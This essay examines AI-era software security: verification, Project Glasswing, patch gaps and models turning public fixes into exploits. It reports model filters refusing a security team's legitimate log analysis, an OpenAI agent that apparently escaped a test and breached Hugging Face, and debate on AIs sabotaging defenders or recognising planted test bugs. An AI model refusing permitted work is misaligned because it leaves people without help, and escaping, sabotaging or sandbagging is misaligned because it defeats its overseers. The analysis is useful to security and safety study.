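The method fails when everyone forgets the same thing. Buterin admits that Ethereum could end up with ten versions of the program that executes its contracts, all provably equivalent and all with the same fatal flaw. He considers this much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions. Yoichi Hirai, who works on verifying Ethereum software, recommends building on languages simple enough to describe in a few pages, so that people can compare the definitions with what they know (*Your guide to formal verification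 when machines write Lean proofs*, April 2026).

How much the exception matters depends on the property. It is easy to specify that an image library shouldn't write outside its memory, and the same specification works for every image library. Encryption is harder to specify, but experts have spent decades working out what a secure scheme must withstand. Access rules are the hardest, because they differ between organisations and are partly unwritten. For example, a hospital that wants nurses to see only their own patients' records, except in an emergency, has to define what counts as an emergency.

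Models aren't especially good at writing specifications yet. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description for 92% of the VeriContest problems but a correct specification for only 48%. These were also puzzles with a single right answer, unlike the problems hospitals have. Newer models should do better, but they can't look up a rule that the hospital hasn't decided on.

So Buterin was partly right to dismiss the exception for questions like whether an attacker can gain root access, because the software failures that let a stranger take over a machine are mostly violations of simple properties. But unless somebody chose the right property to prove, a proof won't settle whether a person with a legitimate account can do something he shouldn't.

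### A small core and sandboxed edges

Because verification takes a lot of work and specifications are hard to write, Buterin proposes verifying very little. He expects software to divide into a secure core and insecure edges. Developers would keep the core small, or even shrink it, and use the gains from AI to make it safer. The edges could be as large and as badly written as people like, because each would run in a sandbox with only the permissions it needs. His candidates for the core are parts of the operating system, Ethereum, some hardware, and the systems that control connected devices.

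The pump controller could work this way. Suppose it needs 200,000 lines of networking code to receive commands, and 3,000 lines to check each command and operate the pump. On a kernel like seL4, the networking code runs in its own compartment and can only hand over messages. An attacker who takes it over can cut the controller off from the network, but he can't start the pump, because the 3,000 lines will reject a command without a valid signature. The developers have to prove those lines and rely on the kernel's proof, which is about 10,000 lines in all, and they can leave the other 200,000 alone. (The hardware has to cooperate too. Some network devices can write directly to any part of memory, which would let an attacker go around the kernel.)

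Isolation doesn't protect what is inside the compartment, though. If a browser gives a bank's website its own sandboxed process, an attacker who takes over that process can't read the user's documents but can read the bank balance. The core also has to exchange data with the isolated code. Firefox runs some third-party libraries in a sandbox called RLBox, which checks each value from them before the rest of the browser uses it. One of the bugs Mozilla found with AI in 2026 was a gap in those checks.

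Memory-safe languages reduce the number of vulnerabilities in the code around the proven core. In Rust, Anna's original code would have stopped with an error on an overlong caption instead of overwriting adjacent memory. Google began to shift new development of Android, its phone operating system, towards memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 they made up 24%, and in November 2025 Google reported that the share had fallen below 20%. It had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines in its older C and C++ code.

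The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage. The C and C++ code is older, so people have had longer to find its bugs, and developers may have kept the riskiest jobs in the old languages. But these differences can hardly explain a factor of several thousand. Google also got most of the benefit without rewriting the old code, since most memory bugs are in new or recently changed code.

Rust doesn't prevent logic errors, like the one that lasted nearly 25 years in curl, and it lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe". A proof can cover some of these gaps. In August 2026 Runtime Verification, a company in the same business as Galois, described rewriting a piece of the Linux kernel in Rust and proving that no input can cause undefined behavior. Rust alone provides much of this guarantee. The proof doesn't rule out the code running forever, so an attacker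 might still be able to make it hang.

Developers can sometimes block a whole kind of attack without a proof or a new programming language. Mozilla did so by freezing the prototypes that attackers had used to escape Firefox's sandbox. The AI models' failed attempts in 2026 are good evidence that the change worked, because the models were trying to escape rather than test the defence, and they repeatedly tried a route that had worked on earlier versions. They did escape by other routes, however.

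### How layers multiply

Imperfect layers can still form a strong defence if an attacker must get through all of them. Suppose a browser has two layers, and each has a 30% chance of containing a hole that a certain attacker can find and use. If the chances are independent, the chance that the attacker can get through both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. A third such layer would cut this to 2.7%.

A 9% chance that an attacker can get in is still high for software that people's lives depend on, particularly if the software keeps changing. If each new release carried an independent 9% chance, the chance that an attacker could get into at least one of ten releases would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. If the developers replaced one layer with a verified core that had only a 1% chance of a usable hole, the chance would fall to 0.3% for a single release and about 3% for ten.

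The chances aren't independent if the layers share code. If the browser uses Anna's library on both sides of the sandbox, one missing check lets an attacker through both layers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw like this, and each layer's own flaws raise its total chance of being breached to 30%. The attacker then gets through both about 14% of the time instead of 9%. If the layers shared all their flaws, the second would add no protection and the figure would be 30%. Layers can also fail together because they run on the same processor, as Meltdown showed, or because the same team wrote both and missed the same kinds of mistakes.

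The one potential memory vulnerability that Google found in Android's Rust code shows how one layer of defense can contain a failure in another. It was a buffer overflow in a library for opening pictures, in code with some of Rust's checks switched off. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, places guard areas around large blocks, so the overflow would have crashed the program instead of giving an attacker control. Other people had written the allocator separately for a different purpose, so it didn't share the library's mistake.

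Better tools for attackers weaken all the searched layers at once. If a new model doubles an attacker's chance of finding a hole in each of two layers, from 30% to 60%, the chance of getting through both rises from 9% to 36%. Developers can use the same model to find the holes first. A verified layer holds up better because no model can find a violation of a property that the code has, so the attacker can only look for holes in whatever the proof left out.

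## Whether developers get the tools first and use them

Developers can use a new model to find holes before attackers do only if they get the model in time and then fix the holes they find. Premises 2 to 4 of Buterin's argument assume they will. The largest test so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public.

### Project Glasswing

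Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, and promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). One early find was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a program for encoding and decoding video. It was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

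By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic also searched over 1,000 open-source projects. It had people, mostly at outside security firms, check 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were in fact high or critical.

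Fixing the bugs went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count left out some patches. But it also acknowledged that it was adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much to do.

Anthropic's count for open-source software on 2 November covers bugs of every severity:

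| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible bug | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a firm reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers patched it | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they received. Most of the 37,966 candidates had not been reviewed by anyone outside Anthropic. Thousands of confirmed bugs were still unreported, though some were duplicates or too minor to fix.

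VulnCheck, a security firm, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project and found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* called it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the bugs, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic has since published details of some findings, and it posts a digital fingerprint of the others so that people can later check that it hasn't changed them. It still hasn't said how many of their 10,000 vulnerabilities the partners have fixed.

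### Six months' notice

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power and water suppliers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

Attackers would gain most from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best ones trailed the leading closed models in cybersecurity by 6 to 7 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

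An open model that trailed Mythos Preview by six or seven months would have appeared in October or November 2026, so the first partners' head start is probably almost over. It may last a little longer, because Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already made it pointless to debate who should have access.

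That goes too far, because even a few months can be enough. Suppose a new model reveals 200 vulnerabilities in a program whose developers can fix 40 a month. They need five months. If attackers get an equally good model after six months, the developers finish in time. If attackers get it after four, 40 vulnerabilities remain. The developers get a fresh head start with each new model, as long as they are among the first to receive it. (A government with its own AI laboratory may not have to wait for an open model at all.)

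Anna isn't a Glasswing partner, so she has no head start. She could still use a model as good as the attackers' to check new code before releasing it, which is all premise 2 requires, but she needs a model that will agree to check the code.

### Whom the restrictions hinder

AI companies put filters on their public models to block requests that resemble an attack, and a search for exploitable bugs can look like one. Attackers who use an open model may not face this obstacle. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

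In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team tried to analyse the log of 17,000 events with American models. The models' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real exploits and stolen passwords, so the team used GLM-5.2 instead. The agent turned out to be an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. xlr8harder concludes in *Secure Everything* that restrictions "only bind one side", since attackers will bypass the controls or build their own models.

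Anthropic says that no company yet has safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and that without them a model like Mythos Preview would let almost anyone exploit flawed software cheaply. The security firm zkSecurity writes in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that most attackers adapt faster than most defenders. If so, giving everybody the best model on the same day would help attackers first.

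The complaint is weak against the decision to hold back Mythos Preview, which kept the model from most attackers for months. It is stronger against filters on public models, because those can stop a maintainer from doing what attackers can do with a model they download for free. One remedy is to vet users instead of blocking requests. In October Anthropic began offering its most capable models, with fewer filters, to security professionals who qualify. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected researchers first, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026). These schemes will have to become far larger, since Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools.

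### If nobody can trust the best AI

Vetting depends on the AI being on the side of whoever is using it. In AI 2027 it isn't, and Kokotajlo made this point his main reply to Buterin on the forum LessWrong. Neither the leading American company nor its Chinese rival ever learns to make its AIs loyal to anyone, so defenders have no trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the leading company's.

Kokotajlo also fears that a six-month lead is too long. The stronger AI might think of a strategy that the defenders' AI had missed, or find a way to sabotage the defenders' countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months.

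Other commenters doubted that competition would help much. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might share the same faults. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

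Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, was less worried. He thought a six-month delay would be fine, because both an AI takeover and the construction of physical defences would take years. If he is right, the world could be reasonably safe with only one company knowing how to make trustworthy AI. That would be a reason not to merge all the AI projects into one.

Davidson suggested checking for sabotage by asking the AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defence and asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had omitted, its developers would have grounds for suspicion and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo replied that people would never agree on whether an omission was sinister. Davidson conceded that a company was unlikely to go to so much trouble.

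These arguments concern defence in general, including air filters, persuasion and armies. Davidson's point about timing is weaker for bug-finding, because a hacker doesn't need years to build anything. His test for sabotage works better here, because developers can plant bugs in a program, as DARPA did, and see whether the AI reports them. However, a clever AI might recognise the planted bugs and report only those.

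Proofs are safer because Anna doesn't have to trust whoever wrote them. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, expects a hostile superintelligence to get around this by exploiting bugs in the proof checker, and Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture makes that easy to believe. But the criminals and governments that developers face today are much weaker opponents than a superintelligence that is already loose. The restricted claim could be true of these current attackers even if Kokotajlo is right about AI 2027.

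### Whether the bigger spender wins

Developers who have a good model must still decide how long to run it. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), Drew Breunig argued that to harden a system, its developers must now spend more on tokens to look for exploits than attackers will. A token is a short piece of text, and AI companies charge by the token. He compared this to cryptocurrencies in which computers compete by guessing, so whoever can afford the most guesses usually wins.

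His evidence came from the AI Security Institute, which had AI models attack a simulated company network. The institute estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving when they reached that limit.

Breunig put the cost at $12,500 per attempt, which is probably too high. That is $125 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charges for text the model writes. It charges $25 per million for text the model reads, so the true cost was between $2,500 and $12,500.

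Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, thinks this is the wrong analogy. Enough guesses will always solve a cryptocurrency's puzzle, but running a model again helps only until it has tried every path it can think of. After that, its intelligence is the limit. His example is the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. To find it, a model has to see that a missing check, an arithmetic overflow and a third condition are dangerous in combination. When Sanfilippo tried weaker models, some flagged one of the pieces, but none understood how they fitted together. He concluded that "better models, and faster access to such models, will win".

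Breunig and Sanfilippo could each be right about different bugs. Extra runs help find a bug that the model detects only some of the time, but not one that is beyond its ability to analyze.

Spending more on tokens can partly make up for a weaker model. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models could handle, based on how long a person would need for them. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. The study also found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so using five times the tokens was worth about ten months of progress. An attacker with an open model six months behind the leaders might therefore catch up by spending a few times as much, at least on tasks like these.

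Sanfilippo's view is more encouraging for developers. If a model eventually finds every bug it is capable of finding, Anna can run it until it stops finding bugs, and an attacker with the same model will have nothing left to find. On Breunig's view, she can never be sure that she has spent enough. Even outspending the attacker may not be enough, since in Anderson's model an attacker who searches as long as the developers did can still expect to find dozens of bugs.

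Developers do have one financial advantage, since a single search protects every user. Suppose 1,000 companies use Anna's library and ten attackers each spend $20,000 searching it, without sharing what they find. Any of them could find a bug that she missed, so she may need to search about as hard as all ten together. That would cost $200,000, or $200 for each company. Breunig makes a similar case for open-source code, though he admits that attackers will also spend more on a library that gives them so many victims. Another problem is that each company would prefer to let the others pay for the search.

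### Who does the fixing

Fixing bugs may take more work than finding them. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese article that relays foreign coverage, reports that Firefox's developers now put 27% of their engineering effort into fixing vulnerabilities, up from about 10% a year ago. The share left for other work has fallen by about a fifth, from about 90% to 73%. Anthropic and OpenAI gave Mozilla free use of the models that search for bugs.

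Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is fairly optimistic that AI is moving fast enough for his engineers to fix the weaknesses before attackers can use them. The share may also fall once Mozilla clears its backlog of old bugs, but the faster its developers add new code, the less the share will fall.

Mozilla has far more staff than most open-source projects. It still had to pull in several engineering teams and respond as it would to a security incident when Claude found a first batch of more than 100 bugs early in the year, Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told Axios (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). More than 100 people later contributed code to fix the bugs found with Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*.

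Anna maintains her library in her spare time, about five hours a week. If Anthropic sends her 20 bugs and each takes six hours to understand, fix and test, she needs 24 weeks. That is nearly the whole six-month head start, and she would have no time for other work on the library. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies have patched vulnerabilities faster than open-source maintainers. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests fixes, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of private reporting.

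Project Glasswing's budget was badly balanced for this problem. Anthropic offered up to $100 million to cover use of the model but gave $4 million to open-source groups. Split evenly, the donations would come to $4,000 for each of the 1,000 projects Glasswing searched. Anthropic now plans to shift its support towards fixing bugs and getting the patches to users.

Small projects also attract more attackers than they used to. zkSecurity cites figures from PeckShield, which tracks cryptocurrency thefts. PeckShield counted 16 hacks in January 2026, around 40 in each month from April to June, and a record 50 in August. August's losses were only about half of July's, so thieves seem to be attacking more often but taking less each time. zkSecurity thinks AI has made projects worth robbing that were once too small to justify weeks of expert work. (It sells security audits, and it doesn't separate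 the hacks that involved AI from the rest.)

Some of the victims could easily have protected themselves. Two projects used cryptographic proofs to decide who could withdraw money, but hadn't finished setting up the software that checked those proofs. Friendly hackers used the mistake to rescue about $1.5 million from one project, and someone drained the other. According to zkSecurity, an AI detects this mistake immediately when given a very simple prompt. Premise 4 therefore failed even though the developers had access to a good enough tool.

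### Making manufacturers pay

Software companies have usually been able to leave most of the cost of a breach to their customers. Suppose $500,000 of fixes would prevent a 10% chance of a breach that would cost a company $1 million and its customers $20 million. The fixes would save the company only $100,000 on average, so it won't pay for them. If it also had to compensate its customers for their losses, the fixes would save it $2.1 million on average.

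Two European Union laws push companies to find and fix vulnerabilities. One is the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell such a product with a known exploitable vulnerability. They must also test its security regularly and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The most serious violations of the Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's reporting rules already apply, and manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

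The other law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving negligence. A product can count as defective because it lacked a security update. The directive doesn't cover a business's lost revenue, so software companies will still escape much of the cost of an attack.

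The word "known" in the Cyber Resilience Act could give manufacturers a reason not to look for vulnerabilities. The duty to test should limit this, but the Act doesn't specify how hard they must search or require them to use AI. As AI searches become cheap and routine, regulators may decide that a manufacturer who skipped one hasn't tested properly.

Neither law punishes a volunteer like Anna, who gives her library away and doesn't make a business of it. But under the Cyber Resilience Act, companies that build the library into their products must take care that it doesn't make those products insecure, and must tell her about any vulnerability they find in it. Hundreds of companies could end up reporting the same bugs to her. They must also fix the flaw in their own products, though, and if they write a patch, they must share it with her.

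## Software that is already in use

After Anna has a patch, whether she wrote it or got it from a manufacturer, she still has to distribute it to everyone who uses her library. Many users don't run the fixed code, contrary to premise 5 of Buterin's argument, and each fix Anna publishes puts them in more danger.

### Two delays

Anna keeps her source code on a public website, so attackers can start comparing the old code with the new as soon as she adds the length check. The browser's makers then have to put the new version of her library into the browser, test it and release an update. Users then have to install it. Attackers can study the fix throughout this period, which security researchers call the patch gap.

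Suppose a million people use the browser, and each week half of those who still have the old version update. If attackers need 59 days to turn the patch into an exploit, only about 2,900 people still have the hole when they finish. If they need one day, about 906,000 do. (Real users are less tidy than this, and the last few percent can take months, as they did with Heartbleed.)

Attackers often needed weeks to exploit n-days. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. It also mentions WannaCry, which struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, but this is a poor example because WannaCry used EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA had before the patch existed.

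### From patch to exploit in hours

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI speeds this up. They took 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages. For each fix, they gave six Claude models the changed lines, the severity rating and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and didn't see Mozilla's private bug reports.

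A model first had to write an input that crashed the old version but not the new one, to show that it had found the right bug. Claude Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 fixes, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then wrote working exploits for eight. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, with its safeguards switched off, wrote two working exploits. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to release these fixes after they appeared in its public code.

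The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to compare the compiled programs, which is much harder. Mythos Preview still triggered 18 of the flaws and wrote full exploits for eight, at an average cost of about $2,000. The other models wrote none. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a customer's machines and forces a restart only on day 11.

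Neither test amounts to a complete attack. The Firefox exploits ran against one component outside the browser, so an attacker would also have needed a way out of the sandbox. The Windows exploits help only someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. An attacker also has to choose victims, reach them and avoid detection. When the study came out in June, few people outside Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview.

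By October an open-weight model could turn public security fixes into working attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. The model attacked all six versions of Firefox that came out between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each was released, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. The attacks would have copied a file from the computer of a user who visited the attacker's web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

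The price doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment, and roughly another $100,000 on Chrome without breaking into it. They don't regard that failure as strong evidence that Chrome would withstand a better model. GLM 5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159, which should make the next attack harder.

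Mozilla has seen signs of the same problem. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, reports that Mozilla found GLM 5.3 could probably use some of Mozilla's fixes to exploit bugs that stronger models had discovered. This limits the value of giving developers the best models first. They can use the head start to find bugs that attackers' models would miss, but once they publish a fix, a weaker model may be able to exploit a bug that it could not have found.

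In 2004 Rescorla worried that publishing fixes might do more harm than good, because a fix reveals a bug that attackers might otherwise never have found. AI has increased that danger, since attackers can now use a fix to build an attack within hours. But attackers are also more likely to find the bug without the fix, because if one model finds it today, somebody else's may find it next year. Developers can therefore no longer safely leave a bug unfixed, even though fixing it endangers people who are slow to update.

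### Hundreds of fixes at once

Developers are also publishing far more fixes than before. Antipov reports that Firefox's developers have released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as they did in the same period of 2025.

Linux may be the next software to need a large number of patches. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the October run in which GPT-6 Cyber wrote 948 exploits for the Linux kernel and a patch for each flaw. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the system found these flaws itself, starting from 2,308 suspected ones, so the run is better evidence of how many patches Linux users will have to install than of how quickly attackers can exploit a published patch, which it didn't measure.

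When the ten-day run and analysis ended, Linux's developers had fixed 61 of the 948 holes, were preparing patches for 43 more and were discussing 299 in public. They did some of this work independently of OpenAI. If they fixed all 948 over a year, or about 79 a month, a company that updates its servers once a month would have about 79 of these holes open the day before each update, all visible in the public code.

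Large organisations already have trouble keeping up with vulnerabilities. According to Chauvin, 48,000 were published in 2025. He writes that an organisation may have a backlog of tens of thousands of cases and often needs several weeks to deal with one. A vulnerability found on 200 machines counts as 200 cases.

Administrators with such a backlog have to decide what to fix first, and many use the developer's estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Triggering a flaw is much easier than exploiting it, so this doesn't show that the 13 ratings were wrong. But the model did write a full exploit for one flaw that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Chauvin sees one benefit for defenders, since a developer who can cheaply test whether a flaw is exploitable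 can tell customers which patches are urgent.

### Machines that fall behind

The coverage model from Garfinkel and Dafoe assumes that a vulnerability is harmless once the developers have found it. That is true only of a machine with the fix installed. On a machine that never updates, an attacker can use everything he has found, and also whatever he can learn from the developers' patches. If he can exploit all of them, the number available to him is

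*N* × (1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)),

where *a* and *d* are again the shares that the attacker and the developers have found. For a program with 1,000 vulnerabilities, all already in use when the search begins, the results are:

| Coverage on each side | Usable on an updated machine | Usable on a machine that never updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| 50% | 250 | 750 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 999.9 |

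The last column is an upper limit, since even Mythos Preview couldn't build exploits from most of the patches it was given. Still, in the model, better bug-finding on both sides makes the neglected machine less safe and eventually makes the updated one safer. Neglecting updates only doubles the number of holes when both sides are bad at finding bugs, but multiplies it by a hundred when both are very good.

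Some owners can't update their software even if they want to. Chauvin notes that household gadgets and the small computers in critical infrastructure rarely receive updates, and that some older ones can't accept them. Sometimes developers have dropped support for old hardware or abandoned a project that many people still use. Xiao and colleagues add medical devices and industrial control systems to these examples. A factory may be able to stop its machines for maintenance only on fixed dates, and a hospital may need the manufacturer to supply any change to a scanner's software. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that developers of safety-critical products must go through a long approval process before releasing a fix. The reader expected those rules to change, but thought it would take years.

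Other organisations could update their software but don't. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations". These organisations rely on old software and have few security staff, whereas companies like Google can adopt a new defence soon after it appears. The British government found that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Trailing-edge companies tend to spend much more on security after an attack than before one.

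Murphy and Stone think this may have been a reasonable gamble. There were never enough skilled criminals to attack every vulnerable company, so a small firm could expect them to go elsewhere. If AI does most of the work cheaply, an attack that wasn't worth two weeks of an expert's time becomes worth making against that firm and thousands like it.

Their 2025 paper came before any of the exploit tests, and it predicts a surge in attacks without measuring one. But the tests support its main assumption, that exploits would become cheap. The paper is also a fair criticism of models like Garfinkel and Dafoe's, in which both sides invest more, because those models don't apply to a company that doesn't respond to better attacks.

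### Updates that break things

One reason organisations delay updates is that an update can itself break their computers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines couldn't start again until somebody repaired them by hand. No attacker was involved. The company traced the crash to a mistake much like Anna's, in which a program written to take 20 values tried to read a 21st and had no check to stop it.

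CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone at once. Sending it to a few machines first would have revealed the problem, which is why services like Windows Autopatch spread an update over several days. During those days, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes and attack machines that haven't received it. A slower rollout therefore limits the damage from a faulty update but increases the risk of an attack.

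AI can make delaying an update riskier than installing it untested. Suppose an update has a 0.2% chance of stopping a factory, which would cost $1 million, and two weeks of testing would catch the problem. Installing the update immediately costs $2,000 on average. If an attack would also cost $1 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening during those two weeks, waiting costs only $1,000 on average, so the factory should test first. If AI raises the chance of an attack to 1%, waiting costs $10,000 on average, so the factory should install the update immediately.

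That reasoning depends on good patches. If developers rush out hundreds of fixes, many of them written by AI, the chance that one breaks something could rise. An AI that tests updates would then help more than one that writes them. Schneier suggests testing each update on an AI-generated copy of the customer's systems, which might take hours instead of the weeks people need.

### Faster releases

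Mozilla has done more than most developers to close the patch gap. According to Antipov, it has halved the time between major versions and ships updates every week. Braun and Kerschbaumer confirm the faster release cycle. Mozilla also keeps the tests for its fixes private until the release, since a test that triggers the bug would save attackers a lot of work.

A week is still longer than the 12 to 48 hours that GLM 5.3 needed. If fixes enter the public code at random times during the week and ship at the end of it, five out of seven will be public for more than two days before any user can install them. Mozilla can't release each fix immediately, because a browser needs several days of testing. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the fixes themselves private until they are ready to ship. That would nearly eliminate the first delay, but it is awkward for a project that develops its code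 in public.

Mozilla instead plans to publish fixes for different layers of Firefox at different times. If it publishes a fix for the code that handles web pages and one for the sandbox in the same week, an attacker may learn both of the flaws they need from the patches. Spacing out the fixes is intended to make the attacker find one of the flaws themselves. This should help against most attackers, but GLM 5.3 had found a flaw of its own to combine with the published ones. Mozilla has given no date for the change.

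Automatic updates address the second delay. Firefox downloads updates in the background and needs only a restart, and Microsoft can apply some urgent Windows fixes without one. Automatic updates work well for a laptop that somebody restarts most days, but not for a machine that has to run all year.

### Protecting software that nobody can fix

If a program can't be changed, its owner may be able to keep dangerous input away from it. Schneier imagines AI systems that continuously examine incoming data and block attacks before they reach old software.

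Such a filter can be quite reliable when it targets one known flaw. A company stuck with an old version of Anna's library could reject any picture whose caption is longer than 256 characters. But the filter can't check a file that arrives encrypted, and it has to read the caption's length exactly as the library does. It also does nothing about flaws the company doesn't know about. A filter that looks for suspicious input in general would cover more of those flaws, but it would have the usual weakness of defences that try to recognise an attacker.

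Replacing the old code is a more permanent remedy. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to memory-safe languages. AI seems to have made this much easier, judging by the conversions of zlib to Lean and part of the Linux kernel to Rust. But other programs may depend on undocumented behavior in the old code, including its bugs. Somebody also has to install the new version, so rewriting can't help a camera that doesn't accept updates.

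Schneier's most ambitious idea is a self-healing network. AI agents would continuously search all the software an organisation runs, then write and install a patch for each vulnerability they find, without waiting for the developer. They would also share what they find, so that one organisation's discovery could protect everyone who uses the same program. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced tools for automating the whole patching process, which would be a step towards such a network.

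This would help most with software whose developers are slow or have disappeared. But software companies usually control when and how their products are patched, so Schneier expects that licence agreements would have to change. It is also unclear who would pay if a customer's AI broke a program by altering it without the maker's permission. Schneier is less sure that AI will become good at patching than at finding bugs, and the agents' record of partial fixes supports his doubt. An agent with permission to rewrite every program in a company would also be an extremely valuable target for hijacking. Schneier admits that attackers might manipulate the defensive AIs, and that nobody knows whether this problem can be solved.

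### How long the transition might last

The patch gap matters only for vulnerabilities that developers find after release. If developers eventually catch nearly all vulnerabilities before release, attackers will have few patches to study, and installing patches late won't matter much. The length of the transition therefore depends on how fast developers fix their old bugs and how long people keep using old versions.

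Firefox's monthly count of security fixes fell from 423 in April to about 334 at October's pace. If it keeps falling by the same percentage every six months, it will return to the 2025 level of about 25 in about five and a half years. If it halves every six months instead, that will take a little under two years. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, especially as the amount of searching for bugs changed between them, but they make Chauvin's expectation of a rough 2026 and 2027 look slightly optimistic.

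Developers are further from finding every flaw in Linux. A July search with GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 exploitable flaws for about $514,000. The October search cost a little over twice as much and found 948, even though developers had spent three more months fixing the kernel. If they kept fixing 61 every ten days, they would need about five months to fix those 948. A stronger model might then find hundreds more.

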